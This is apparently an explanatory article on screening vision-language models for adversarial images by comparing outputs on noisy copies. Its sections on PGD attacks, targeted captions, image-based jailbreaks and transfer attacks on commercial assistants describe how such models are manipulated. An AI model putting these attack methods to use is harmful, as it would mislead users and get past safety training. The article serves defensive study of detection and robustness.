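# Detecting adversarial images in vision-language models by testing noisy copies

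## What is a noise-based screen, and why use one on a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes both images and text as input. An attacker can change the model's output by computing a faint pattern and adding it to a photograph, which still looks ordinary to people. The altered photograph is called an adversarial image, and any image that hasn't been altered to mislead the model is called benign. A noise-based screen tries to detect adversarial images before anyone relies on the model's output. It makes several copies of an incoming image, adds random noise to each, and runs the model on all of them. It flags the image if the outputs disagree or if the model's internal representation of the image changes by an unusual amount.

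In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) had an image generator draw an armchair in the shape of an avocado. BLIP-2, a model that writes captions, described the picture as a stuffed chair in the shape of an avocado. They then altered the picture to make the model read it as "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911", and BLIP-2 described the altered picture as a pencil drawing of a sports car. The two pictures look the same to a person. The effect can also last beyond one reply. When they sent another altered image to MiniGPT-4, an early open chat model with image input, it gave answers about a robot playing in a field, and its answers to follow-up questions were wrong too.

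### Matching models and answering models

BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 are answering models. Each attaches an image encoder to a language model, which takes an image and usually a question, and replies in free text. Commercial assistants that accept images also behave this way, although their makers do not publish the details.

A matching model, such as CLIP or ImageBind, scores how well an image fits each of several texts, but doesn't generate text. It has one encoder for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into a vector called an embedding. Training moves the embedding of an image closer to the embedding of a text that describes it. ImageBind turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, into an embedding of 1,024 numbers.

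Classification then comes down to comparison. The user writes one short text per label, for CLIP usually "a photo of" followed by the class name. The model encodes these texts and the image, computes a similarity $s_i$ between the image and each text, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The label with the highest probability wins. Nobody has to train the model on those labels first.

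On ordinary photographs this works very well. In *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*, Salman, Shams and colleagues (2024) ran ImageBind on the 13,394 images of Imagenette, a ten-class photo collection, and it labelled 99.38% of them correctly. They then altered each image nine times, once for each of the other classes, to move its embedding towards a typical embedding of that class. Accuracy on the altered images was 0%. For example, an altered photograph of a parachute still looked like a parachute, but ImageBind labelled it "tench", a freshwater fish, with high confidence.

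### How an attacker makes the change, and what for

The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that makes the model's error as large as possible while staying small:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label $y$. The attack budget $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. Zhao and colleagues used 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

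The standard method for this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). For every pixel value, it computes which direction of change would raise the loss, then moves the value a small step in that direction. If a value exceeds the budget, PGD moves it back to the limit. It then repeats these steps, 100 times in the attacks that Zhao and colleagues prepared on open models. Those attacks took less than a second per image on one graphics processor.

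An attacker who can read the model's weights needs only a small perturbation budget to fool it. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports that CLIP labels 61.51% of benign images correctly on average across 16 datasets. Ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255 reduced that average to 2.70%, and a budget of 4/255 reduced it to 0.09%.

An attacker may only want a wrong label, or any wrong answer. That is the easiest aim, and the formula above describes it.

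Making a model produce a specific caption takes more work than making it produce any wrong one. Zhao and colleagues used an image generator to turn the caption they wanted into a picture, then altered the original image until its embedding resembled that picture's embedding. They did this using CLIP and similar open models, then gave the altered image to other models, hoping it would have the same effect. For the avocado chair, they then refined the image by repeatedly querying BLIP-2.

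The remaining aim is a jailbreak, in which the model gives an answer that its safety training would normally make it refuse. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, measure this by pairing an image with about 1,200 prompts that tend to draw toxic text and counting the replies in which any toxicity score exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. MiniGPT-4 exceeded 0.5 on 34.8% of the prompts even with a clean image, so results for adversarial images need to be compared with that baseline. Jailbreak tests also use larger changes to the image, since someone who sends it to the model himself has little reason to keep the pattern invisible. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses budgets of 16/255, 64/255 and 128/255, the last of which lets every pixel value move by half the full range.

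Both models and attacks have improved a great deal since 2023. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used three open CLIP encoders to prepare altered images, then sent them to commercial models whose weights they could not see. They used 1,000 pairs of a source picture and a target picture, with a budget of 16/255. The model's caption for the altered picture matched its caption for the target in 44.5% of cases for GPT-5.4, 50.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Switching on step-by-step reasoning changed these rates by less than three percentage points. They also tested the 2023 attack by Zhao and colleagues on 100 pairs, and it succeeded 0 or 1% of the time on the same commercial models.

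In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a different attack at the same budget on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7. They report that it transferred more successfully than seven earlier attacks. In both studies, the researchers tested their own attack and used a language model to judge whether two captions were alike, so the exact percentages warrant some caution. The evidence that the attacks work at all on models from spring 2026 seems strong. Models also show signs of becoming more resistant. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), one attack succeeded 69.0% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and 32.9% on GPT-5 Nano, but those tests altered the text along with the image, so they do not isolate the effect of the image.

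### The steps of a screen

Published screens differ in nearly every detail, but they share a procedure:

1. Make copies. For a noisy copy, draw a random number for every pixel value and add it. The standard deviation of these numbers is the noise level, σ. Some screens blur, mask, crop or rotate the image instead.
2. Run the model on the original and on each copy, with the same label texts or the same question.
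3. Compute a disagreement score from the outputs.
4. Compare the score with a threshold, and flag the image if the score falls on the wrong side.

The simplest score for a matching model is the share of noisy copies whose label differs from the original's. Salman and colleagues use a single noisy copy and flag the image only if the two labels differ. ImageBind labelled an altered parachute image "tench", but when noise was added at σ = 0.03, it labelled most copies "parachute" again, so those copies would reveal the alteration.

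A score can also come from the embedding, which may shift well before the label does. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) average the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) between the image's embedding and that of each slightly transformed copy. A small trained classifier then uses this average and several other measurements to make the decision. For a model that answers in free text, the score has to measure how much several answers differ, which is harder.

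The screen uses a threshold because noise also affects how a model answers benign images. When Wang, Zuo and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.1 to the images in MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, the score of the open model InternVL2 fell from 59.9 to 54.4. The same noise raised MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic replies from 34.8% to 44.1%. Some disagreement among copies is therefore normal, and an operator would do better to use the copies only for comparison and return the answer to the original image.

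### Measuring how well a screen works

Suppose a tester runs a screen on 10 adversarial images and 20 benign ones. The screen flags 8 of the adversarial images and 2 of the benign ones. Its true-positive rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its false-positive rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%. Some papers give only the detection accuracy, the share of all images that the screen sorts correctly, which here is 26 out of 30, or 87%.

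All of these depend on the threshold. With a stricter one, the screen might catch 9 adversarial images and wrongly flag 6 benign ones. The AUC is calculated from the scores alone, without a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one adversarial and one benign image in which the adversarial image has the higher score, with ties counted as half. If there are 200 pairs, and the adversarial image scores higher in 180 and ties in 8, the AUC is 184 out of 200, or 92%. A screen that scores at random gets 50%. Ties are common in practice because the share of changed labels among five copies can take only six values.

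A screen with a high AUC can still be unusable, because real traffic is rarely one-third adversarial. If the same screen, with its 80% true-positive rate and 10% false-positive rate, checks 10,000 images of which 10 are adversarial, it catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 999 benign images. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Operators therefore most need to know the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, which an AUC does not provide.

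### Why screen the input instead of retraining the model

The main alternative is to make the model itself harder to mislead. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial images during training and teach the model to handle them correctly. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach as more robust but says it takes more resources, and notes a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on natural images.

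Xing and colleagues put numbers on that trade-off for CLIP. They retrained its image encoder by three published methods, using adversarial images with a budget of 1/255 made from one dataset, TinyImageNet. They then averaged the results over their 16 other datasets:

| CLIP version | Benign images correct | Under attack at 1/255 | Under attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
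| Retrained on benign images only | 55.80% | 2.91% | 0.96% |
| TeCoA | 40.25% | 26.54% | 6.51% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30% | 28.76% | 7.03% |
| FARE | 51.02% | 20.00% | 1.50% |

Adversarial training does not cause all of the accuracy loss on benign images. Retraining on benign images from the same small dataset already lowers accuracy by nearly six points. TeCoA and PMG-AFT, the two methods that resist attacks best, lose around 20 points in all and still get most adversarial images wrong.

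A screen does not change the model's weights. A benign image that passes gets the same answer it would have received without the screen, so the only benign images affected are those the screen wrongly flags. Screens that compare labels or answers need only the model's outputs, so a company can use one with a commercial model that it accesses through an API and cannot retrain. Screens that compare embeddings need access to an image encoder.

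A noise-based screen adds computation. With ten noisy copies, the model runs eleven times for every image, benign or not. Wang, Zuo and colleagues write that JailGuard, a screen for answering models, identifies jailbreaks effectively but significantly increases the computation needed to run the model. A screen also flags images without repairing them, so the operator still has to refuse each flagged image, pass it to a person or treat it in some other way.

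### Where the idea comes from

Detectors of this kind are older than the models discussed here. Researchers first built them for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2018) simplified each image by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels. They ran the classifier on the original and the simplified version, and flagged the image if the two sets of class probabilities differed too much. Their method used fixed alterations instead of random noise, but it already compared an image with an altered copy of itself.

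In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) added random noise to images and measured how it shifted the gaps between the predicted class's score and the scores of the other classes. In an adversarial image, the shift tends to favour the true class, so the test can sometimes recover the right label as well as flag the image.

In *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, Hu and colleagues (2019) combined a noise test with a count of the steps a new attack needs to push the image into another class. Benign images keep their class under random noise, but a deliberate attack can change it in a few steps. The researchers reasoned that an attacker would struggle to imitate both properties at once, but attackers who knew about these detectors later defeated them.

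All three methods use a list of class scores. A matching model produces similar scores, but for labels that the user writes and can edit at any time, so the old tests need few changes. An answering model may return only a paragraph, and two paragraphs can use different words to describe the same image content.

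## Why would random noise change an adversarial image's output but not a benign one's?

Simple geometry shows that random noise does not mask the attacker's pattern, though that is an obvious guess for why the output changes.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels corresponds to a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, one for each pixel value. Any change to the image is an arrow in that space, with a direction and a length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack that changes every value by the full budget of 8/255 has a length of

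$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\;\approx\;0.0314\times 388\;\approx\;12.2$$

Noise with σ = 0.04 has a length of about 0.04 × 388, or 15.5. That is longer than the attack, but very little of the noise lies along the attacker's pattern. The amount that does is the sum of the products of their corresponding values, divided by the pattern's length. About half the products are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel, and the result has a standard deviation of only 0.04. The same is true for any other direction chosen before the noise is drawn.

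Adding noise changes the strength of the attacker's pattern only slightly, from 12.2 to something like 12.16 or 12.24, so the pattern survives in every noisy copy. The explanation must therefore lie in how the model responds to images close to the one it received.

### How much noise a label can withstand

A classifier divides the space of images into regions, one for each label. A matching model does the same once the user has chosen the label texts. The surface between two regions is called the decision boundary, and the shortest path from an image to this boundary is the smallest change that can alter the label.

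*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares this shortest arrow with one that reaches the boundary in a random direction. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance $r$. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random arrow of length $L$ moves the image only about $L/\sqrt{d}$ towards it. To reach the boundary, the arrow must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as $r$, or nearly 400 times for a 224 by 224 image. The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a cauliflower that a classifier can be made to label as an artichoke. Random noise that causes this error is plainly visible, while the computed pattern that causes it is invisible.

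They also tested a mixed case, in which an attacker may search for the best change but only within a randomly chosen set of $k$ dimensions. The theory predicts that the attacker then needs a change $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as long as the shortest one. If the set contains one in every hundred of the $d$ dimensions, the predicted ratio is 10. The measured average on the classifier VGG-19 was 10.4.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the result to the noise that screens use and to a chosen probability of changing the label. Because such noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, the two factors of $\sqrt{d}$ cancel, and σ has to be comparable to $r$. For a 1% chance of a new label, the paper's bounds put the required σ between 0.33 and 1.10 times the distance to the boundary. The exact figure for a flat boundary between two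 labels is 0.43.

Noise with σ = 0.04 has at least a 1% chance of changing an image's label only if the image lies within about 0.09 of a flat boundary. A typical photograph presumably lies further away than that. An attacker who stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image just across the boundary, where even faint noise can push it back. But many attackers continue well past that point, and their images need a fuller explanation.

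### The linear account

Salman and colleagues worked out what noise does to the embeddings and labels of ImageBind. Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$. For small noise $n$,

$$f(x+n)\;\approx\;f(x)+Jn$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how fast each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value. It has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. With only 1,024 rows, it must leave at least 149,504 independent directions in image space without any effect on the embedding, as far as this approximation goes. More than 99% of the noise's squared length falls in such directions.

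Now take two labels, $a$ and $b$, with text embeddings $t_a$ and $t_b$, and suppose that the model currently chooses $a$. The margin $m$ is the similarity of the image to $a$ minus its similarity to $b$:

$$m=f(x)^{T}(t_a-t_b)$$

The model keeps label $a$ as long as the margin is positive. Under the linear approximation, each pixel's noise adds a small normally distributed amount to the margin, so the margin of a noisy copy is normally distributed too. Its mean is $m$, the margin of the original. Its standard deviation is $\sigma s$, where

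$$s=\|J^{T}(t_a-t_b)\|$$

is the margin's sensitivity: the amount by which it changes per unit of length when the image moves in the direction that affects it most. (This $s$ is unrelated to the similarities $s_i$ in the earlier formula for label probabilities.) The probability that a noisy copy gets label $b$ instead of $a$ is then

$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The ratio $m/s$ is the distance to the boundary when the boundary is flat, so this agrees with the result of Franceschi and colleagues.

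According to the formula, an adversarial image can be fragile because its margin is small or because the attack moved it to a place where the margin is unusually sensitive to pixel changes.

### An illustrative calculation

To illustrate the formula with made-up numbers, suppose a benign image has a margin of 3 and a sensitivity of 10, while an adversarial image has a margin of 1 and a sensitivity of 30. The screen makes ten noisy copies of an image and flags it if any copy gets a different label.

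| Noise level σ | Benign: one copy flips | Benign: flagged with ten copies | Adversarial: one copy flips | Adversarial: flagged with ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost never | almost never | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 0.02 | almost never | almost never | 5% | 39% |
| 0.04 | almost never | almost never | 20% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 37% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 82% | 46% | 99.8% |

At σ = 0.04, the noise changes the benign image's margin of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the label almost never flips. For the adversarial image, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the margin is only 1, so about one copy in five flips. The chance that all ten copies keep the attacker's label is 0.8¹⁰, or about 10%, so the screen catches about 90% of such images.

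More noise helps only up to a point. At σ = 0.3 the screen catches nearly every adversarial image, but it also flags 82% of benign ones. A usable noise level has to be high enough to change the output for adversarial images but too low to change it for benign ones, and a range of such levels exists only if the two kinds of image differ enough in $m/s$. In the example, that ratio is 0.3 for the benign image and 0.033 for the adversarial one. Salman and colleagues found a wide usable range for ImageBind on Imagenette.

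Testing more noisy copies raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. This helps at σ = 0.04, where noise almost never changes the output for a benign image, but hurts at σ = 0.3, where each added copy is another chance of a false alarm.

### Where the linear account fails

The made-up margin of 1 is much smaller than the margins in the actual experiment. The paper lists ImageBind's label probabilities for all nine altered versions of a photograph of a tench. In every case the model gave the attacker's label nearly all the probability and gave "tench" about one part in a billion or less, which is a margin of more than 20. With a margin of 20 and σ = 0.04, the linear formula would need a sensitivity of around 600 to produce even a 20% flip rate.

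Such a sensitivity is conceivable, but the formula has a more basic problem that no value of $s$ can fix. Under the linear approximation, noise doesn't change the mean of the margin. As σ grows, the distribution spreads out around that mean, and the share of copies on the wrong side of zero rises towards 50% but never exceeds it. If there are ten labels, a copy can switch from the attacker's label to any of nine others, so the total share of changed labels can exceed 50%, but no single label can beat the attacker's in more than half of the copies.

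The experiment contradicts this, since most noisy copies of the altered parachute image returned to the true label at σ = 0.03. Salman and colleagues found that at σ = 0.02 every copy still had the attacker's label, with high confidence. They write that other images and classes behaved similarly. Benign photographs kept their labels in all 100 noisy copies at noise levels up to 0.3.

The switch back to the true label is also far too abrupt for the linear formula. If 1% of copies had switched back at σ = 0.02, slightly more than the experiment found, the formula would predict about 6% at σ = 0.03, but more than half did.

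Salman and colleagues computed the singular values of the Jacobian, which measure how strongly the embedding responds along each of its 1,024 main directions, for a parachute photograph and for its "tench" version. The two sets of values differed clearly. The researchers suggest that this difference may play a role, but say they are still investigating the exact mechanism. The difference can be only part of the answer, because singular values describe the linear term, so larger ones would increase the spread of the margin without moving its mean. Larger values would also make an adversarial image's embedding move more than a benign one's under any small noise, but for some attacks it moves less, which is known as false stability.

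### How curvature moves the mean

The next term in the approximation can do what the linear term cannot. Let $g$ be the rate at which the margin changes with each pixel value (so that $s$ is the length of $g$), and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives, which records how that rate itself changes from place to place. Then

$$\text{margin}(x+n)\;\approx\;m+g^{T}n+\tfrac{1}{2}\,n^{T}Hn$$

The middle term averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. The last term depends on squares, which are never negative, so its contributions do not cancel in the same way. Averaged over many noisy copies, it gives

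$$\text{mean margin}\;\approx\;m+\frac{\sigma^{2}}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the trace, adds up the curvature of the margin over all 150,528 dimensions. If the trace is negative, noise lowers the mean margin, and the loss grows with the square of σ. Once the loss exceeds $m$, most copies have a new label.

Another made-up example shows how abrupt the change can be. Let the adversarial image again have a margin of 1, but give it a sensitivity of only 10, the same as the benign image earlier. Let the trace be −3,200. At σ = 0.02 the mean margin falls to 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and about 4% of copies flip. At σ = 0.03 the mean is −0.44 and the standard deviation 0.3, so 93% flip. At σ = 0.04 practically all of them do. (This leaves out the random variation in the squared term, which is negligible if the curvature is spread over many dimensions.)

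Spread evenly, a trace of −3,200 amounts to about −0.02 per dimension. The image lies 0.1 from a boundary that curves around it with a radius of about 470. Because the radius is 4,700 times that distance, the boundary would look flat in a picture of any small cross-section. Noise with σ = 0.03 moves the image 11.6 units, almost all of it sideways. Over that distance the boundary curves inwards by about 11.6² / (2 × 470), or 0.14. This is more than the 0.1 that separated the image from the boundary, so the sideways movement alone puts the noisy copy on the other side.

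This also resolves an apparent conflict with the earlier result. Fawzi and colleagues found in 2016 that boundaries looked nearly flat in cross-sections, and their $\sqrt{d}$ rule depends on low curvature. But for purely random noise on a 224 by 224 image, their proof requires the radius of curvature to be more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. Their rough estimates of the curvature met the much less demanding condition for an attacker who could search a thousandth of the dimensions. A boundary can therefore look flat in cross-sections and still curve enough to reverse the effect of noise.

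### Does the boundary curve the right way?

The explanation works only if the curvature has the right sign, so that random movement around an adversarial image favours the true label. The same movement around a benign image should favour the label the model already gives, or at least not make that label less likely.

A year later, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found this pattern in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. They measured the average curvature of the boundary near original and adversarial images, using two small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images. The average curvature had one sign near 97% of the original images for one classifier and 94% for the other, and the opposite sign near 96% and 93% of the adversarial images.

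These numbers arise because, near an ordinary photograph, the region of the wrong class tends to bulge towards the photograph, with the boundary bending away on all sides. An adversarial image that has only just crossed the boundary sits inside the tip of the bulge. Most long sideways steps from there lead back into the region of the true class, while the same steps from the photograph lead further away from the wrong class.

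The bulge is connected to the rest of its label's region. In 1,000 tests on a larger classifier, the same researchers always found a continuous path between an ordinary photograph and an adversarial image given the same label, and the path never left that label's region.

They turned the difference in curvature into a detector that closely resembles a noise test. It draws random directions, estimates the average curvature along them, and flags the image if movement in those directions tends to favour other labels. It then takes the label that gains most as its estimate of the true one. On ImageNet photographs, the detector distinguished altered images from originals with over 95% accuracy for the classifier GoogLeNet, given the best threshold. With a threshold of zero, it recovered the true label of altered images in 92% of cases for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19. A purely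 linear account does not explain why random directions reveal the true label so often.

Their detector worked less well when they made the same attacks two or five times longer. The curvature at a point is a poor guide to a distant boundary, so this kind of test may miss an image pushed deep into the wrong region. The altered images in the ImageBind experiment had very large margins, but their pixels had changed little. Salman and colleagues report an average signal-to-noise ratio of 47 decibels between altered and original images, which corresponds to a typical change of about 1.1 steps out of 255 and a total length of about 1.7. If their noise levels use the same pixel scale, noise with σ = 0.03 is nearly seven times as long as that. An attack that uses a full budget of 8/255 moves the image seven times as far as the ImageBind attack did, and may not be equally fragile.

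Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) argue in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that earlier work, including the 2016 analysis, estimated curvature inaccurately, and they derive a corrected formula. They applied it to 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and found that, in normally trained networks, the boundary near an image still tended to bend away from it, as in the 2017 measurements. However, every boundary point they examined curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. The curvature was notably larger in the directions that attacks use than in random ones.

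That last finding somewhat weakens the case for the noise test, because noise spreads its length over all directions and puts little into the most curved ones. In the 2017 study, Fawzi and colleagues took the 200 directions in which the boundary curved most, out of the 3,072 that a CIFAR-10 image has. Adversarial changes had 60 to 64% of their length within those directions, while random noise had 25%, as expected by chance. Noise can still have a large effect if slight curvature in the remaining directions adds up, as in the example above, but neither study shows that this happens in a vision-language model.

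Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter and moves it further from the image. If the boundary's curvature causes noisy copies to return to the true label, fewer copies should return on a model trained this way, or they should need more noise to do so. Researchers could check this on the retrained versions of CLIP.

All these curvature measurements come from classifiers with a fixed list of classes, and most used very small images. Salman and colleagues computed only the linear term for ImageBind. Curvature fits their result well and the linear account doesn't, but the curvature explanation remains an inference until someone measures the second-order term in ImageBind.

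### The same argument for models that answer in free text

An answering model has no single margin, since it produces a reply word by word. Wang and colleagues use the loss instead, a number that measures how far the reply is from the text the attacker wants. Their second-order expansion has the same form as the one above. Noise changes the expected loss by about

$$\frac{\sigma^{2}}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H_L)$$

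where $H_L$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

They argue that noise weakens an attack because of how the attacker made the image. PGD and similar methods search for a change to the image that minimizes a loss, which is lower when the model's reply is closer to the attacker's text. If the altered image is at a local minimum, random noise in any direction raises the loss, and the reply drifts away from that text. A benign image did not come from such a search, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a minimum of this loss.

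Wang and colleagues call this explanation a conjecture. They assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the altered image, but an attack that stops after a fixed number of steps, or at the edge of its budget, may not have reached such a point. Their lower bound on the expected rise in loss is also very weak, because it uses only the smallest curvature in any direction, while the expected rise depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A higher loss also doesn't always change the reply, since the loss can rise a good deal before the most likely next word changes.

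The same appendix contains an argument that noise makes benign images less safe, but the reasoning seems wrong. It treats a rise in the loss as a sign of more harmful output, although a higher loss means the reply is further from the harmful text. In the measurements, adding noise to benign images does raise the rate of toxic replies, but the formula does not explain why.

Other measurements in the appendix fit the idea that attacks on answering models depend on precise pixel values. Wang and colleagues treated adversarial images with DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes some of it with an image-generating model. On MiniGPT-4, images altered with a budget of 32/255 produced toxic replies to 59.4% of the prompts. The mildest treatment they tested lowered the rate to 45.5%. At a budget of 64/255, the rate fell from 67.2% to 44.5%. Both lower rates are close to that of a benign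 image with ordinary noise. However, because DiffPure also removes noise, these results do not show how much adding noise alone would lower the rate.

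## Are adversarial images less stable than benign ones, or more?

Whether a screen should flag large or small changes depends on whether noise changes adversarial images more or less than benign ones. If it changes them more, the screen should flag large changes, and if less, small ones. A screen that does the opposite will flag benign images and pass adversarial ones.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, found that small random noise undoes many attacks on image classifiers. Xing and colleagues found that small noise moves CLIP's embedding of an adversarial image less than its embedding of a benign one, which they called false stability. These findings may not conflict, because the first study measured labels and the second measured embeddings, and the attack in the CLIP study is one that noise barely affected in the classifier tests.

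### Which attacks does noise undo?

Wu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with nine methods, using a budget of 8/255. They then added noise to every pixel value of each attacked image, drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255. Most of their classifiers had adversarial training, of which TRADES is one form, and one had ordinary training. The table gives the share of images classified correctly before and after the noise was added, for six of the attacks.

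| Images | Ordinary classifier, before noise | After noise | TRADES classifier, before noise | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 94.78% | 91.32% | 84.92% | 84.69% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 55.83% | 56.03% |
| C&W | 0.00% | 15.97% | 54.47% | 58.65% |
| DeepFool | 0.83% | 74.57% | 58.15% | 65.48% |
| FAB | 0.04% | 84.37% | 53.56% | 69.33% |
| Square | 0.39% | 56.41% | 59.45% | 67.79% |
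| RayS | 0.04% | 79.15% | 59.69% | 71.29% |

The differences between attacks depend largely on where each one stops. DeepFool and FAB look for the smallest change that alters the label, so they leave the image just across the decision boundary. Square and RayS work without access to the model's weights and instead query the model, typically 1,000 to 40,000 times per image. To save queries, they stop at the first success, which also tends to be close to the boundary. PGD keeps raising the loss for a fixed number of steps, 20 in these tests, even after the label has changed. Its images end up further inside the wrong region, and noise as large as the attack budget had no effect on them on the ordinary classifier.

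Because noise did so little against PGD, Wu and colleagues replaced it with a computed change called Hedge Defense. It starts from random noise and takes 20 gradient steps that raise the sum of the losses for all labels. They argue that adversarial training makes the loss for the true label change more slowly around an image than the loss for a wrong label. Raising all the losses together should therefore move the image away from the wrong label first.

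Hedge Defense raised the strongest classifier's accuracy against AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, from 66.16% to 72.66%. Random noise alone raised it to 67.76%. On the ordinary classifier, accuracy against PGD stayed at zero. Xing and colleagues later tried Hedge Defense on CLIP, which has had no adversarial training. It raised average accuracy from 2.70% to 13.81% against an attack at 1/255, but only from 0.09% to 1.19% at 4/255.

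### How false stability shows up in CLIP

Xing and colleagues measure how far noise moves an image's embedding as a fraction of the embedding's length:

$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

Here the noise $n$ is uniform. A τ of 0.1 means that the embedding moved by a tenth of its own length.

In the study that introduced false stability, researchers picked 100 images at random from each of 16 datasets, altered them using PGD with a budget of 1/255, and averaged τ separately for the altered and original images. With noise of 1/255 and 4/255, the average for adversarial images was unusually small. With stronger noise it rose disproportionately, while the average for benign images rose steadily. So even in this study, false stability appeared only under weak noise.

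Weak noise can be larger than the attack. On a 224 by 224 image, uniform noise of 4/255 has an L2 norm of about 3.5, more than twice that of an attack that uses the full budget of 1/255. Yet adding this noise to every attacked image raised CLIP's average accuracy by just over one percentage point, to 3.86%.

In the appendix, Xing and colleagues explain this theoretically with a linear approximation, in which noise $n$ moves the embedding by about $\|Jn\|$, where $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian. They argue that PGD moves an image to a point where the encoder responds very strongly along the attack's direction. Random noise has almost no component in that direction, so it barely moves the embedding. A benign image has no such dominant direction, so they conclude that random noise moves its embedding more.

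This argument is incomplete because random noise also puts almost nothing into any single direction at a benign image. Under the linear approximation, the mean squared movement is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of $J$. False stability therefore requires that sum to be smaller at the adversarial image, and a strong response in one direction would, if anything, make it larger. The argument doesn't explain why the encoder should respond less in all the other directions. PGD may tend to end where the encoder's output has levelled off, but someone would have to measure the Jacobian there to find out.

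The disproportionate rise is also impossible under the linear approximation. If movement grows in proportion to the noise, an image that moves less than another at 4/255 moves less at every noise level. Which image moves more can change only through higher-order terms, such as the curvature that could explain why ImageBind's labels return so abruptly.

### Treating a small movement as a warning sign

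Xing and colleagues use false stability to decide which images to repair. Their defence, called test-time counterattacks, works as follows:

1. Add uniform noise of 4/255 to the incoming image and compute τ.
2. If τ is 0.2 or more, let CLIP label the noisy copy.
3. If τ is below 0.2, treat the image as suspect. Use PGD to find a change of at most 4/255 per pixel value that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it was.
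4. Average the changes from all the PGD steps, with more weight on the later ones, and let CLIP label the result.

The counterattack needs no label, because it only pushes the image away from its current embedding. With two steps, it raised average accuracy on images attacked at 1/255 to 39.17%, while accuracy on benign images fell by less than two points, to 59.75%. Against attacks at 4/255, the counterattack used five steps, which raised accuracy on attacked images to 20.63% and lowered accuracy on benign images to 55.99%.

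They chose the threshold of 0.2 by looking at benign images only. They also tested other values against the attack at 1/255:

| Threshold for τ | Attacked images correct | Benign images correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.56% | 61.63% |
| 0.10 | 18.14% | 61.46% |
| 0.15 | 31.84% | 61.00% |
| 0.20 | 39.17% | 59.75% |
| 0.30 | 43.89% | 54.18% |
| 0.40 | 44.52% | 47.75% |

These accuracies are measured after repair, so they understate how many adversarial images the test flags, but they still show a difference between the two kinds of image. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 increases accuracy by 27 points on adversarial images and reduces it by less than one point on benign images. Above 0.2, the tradeoff gets much worse.

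The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. Images that pass the test receive only weak noise, so any accuracy lost on benign images beyond what that noise causes must come from wrongly flagged ones. On ImageNet, the noise alone leaves 59.34% of benign images correctly classified, but the five-step defence leaves 34.00%. At least a quarter of benign ImageNet images must therefore have fallen below the threshold and been flagged. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets, the two accuracies match to two decimal places, which suggests that the test flagged hardly any benign images there.

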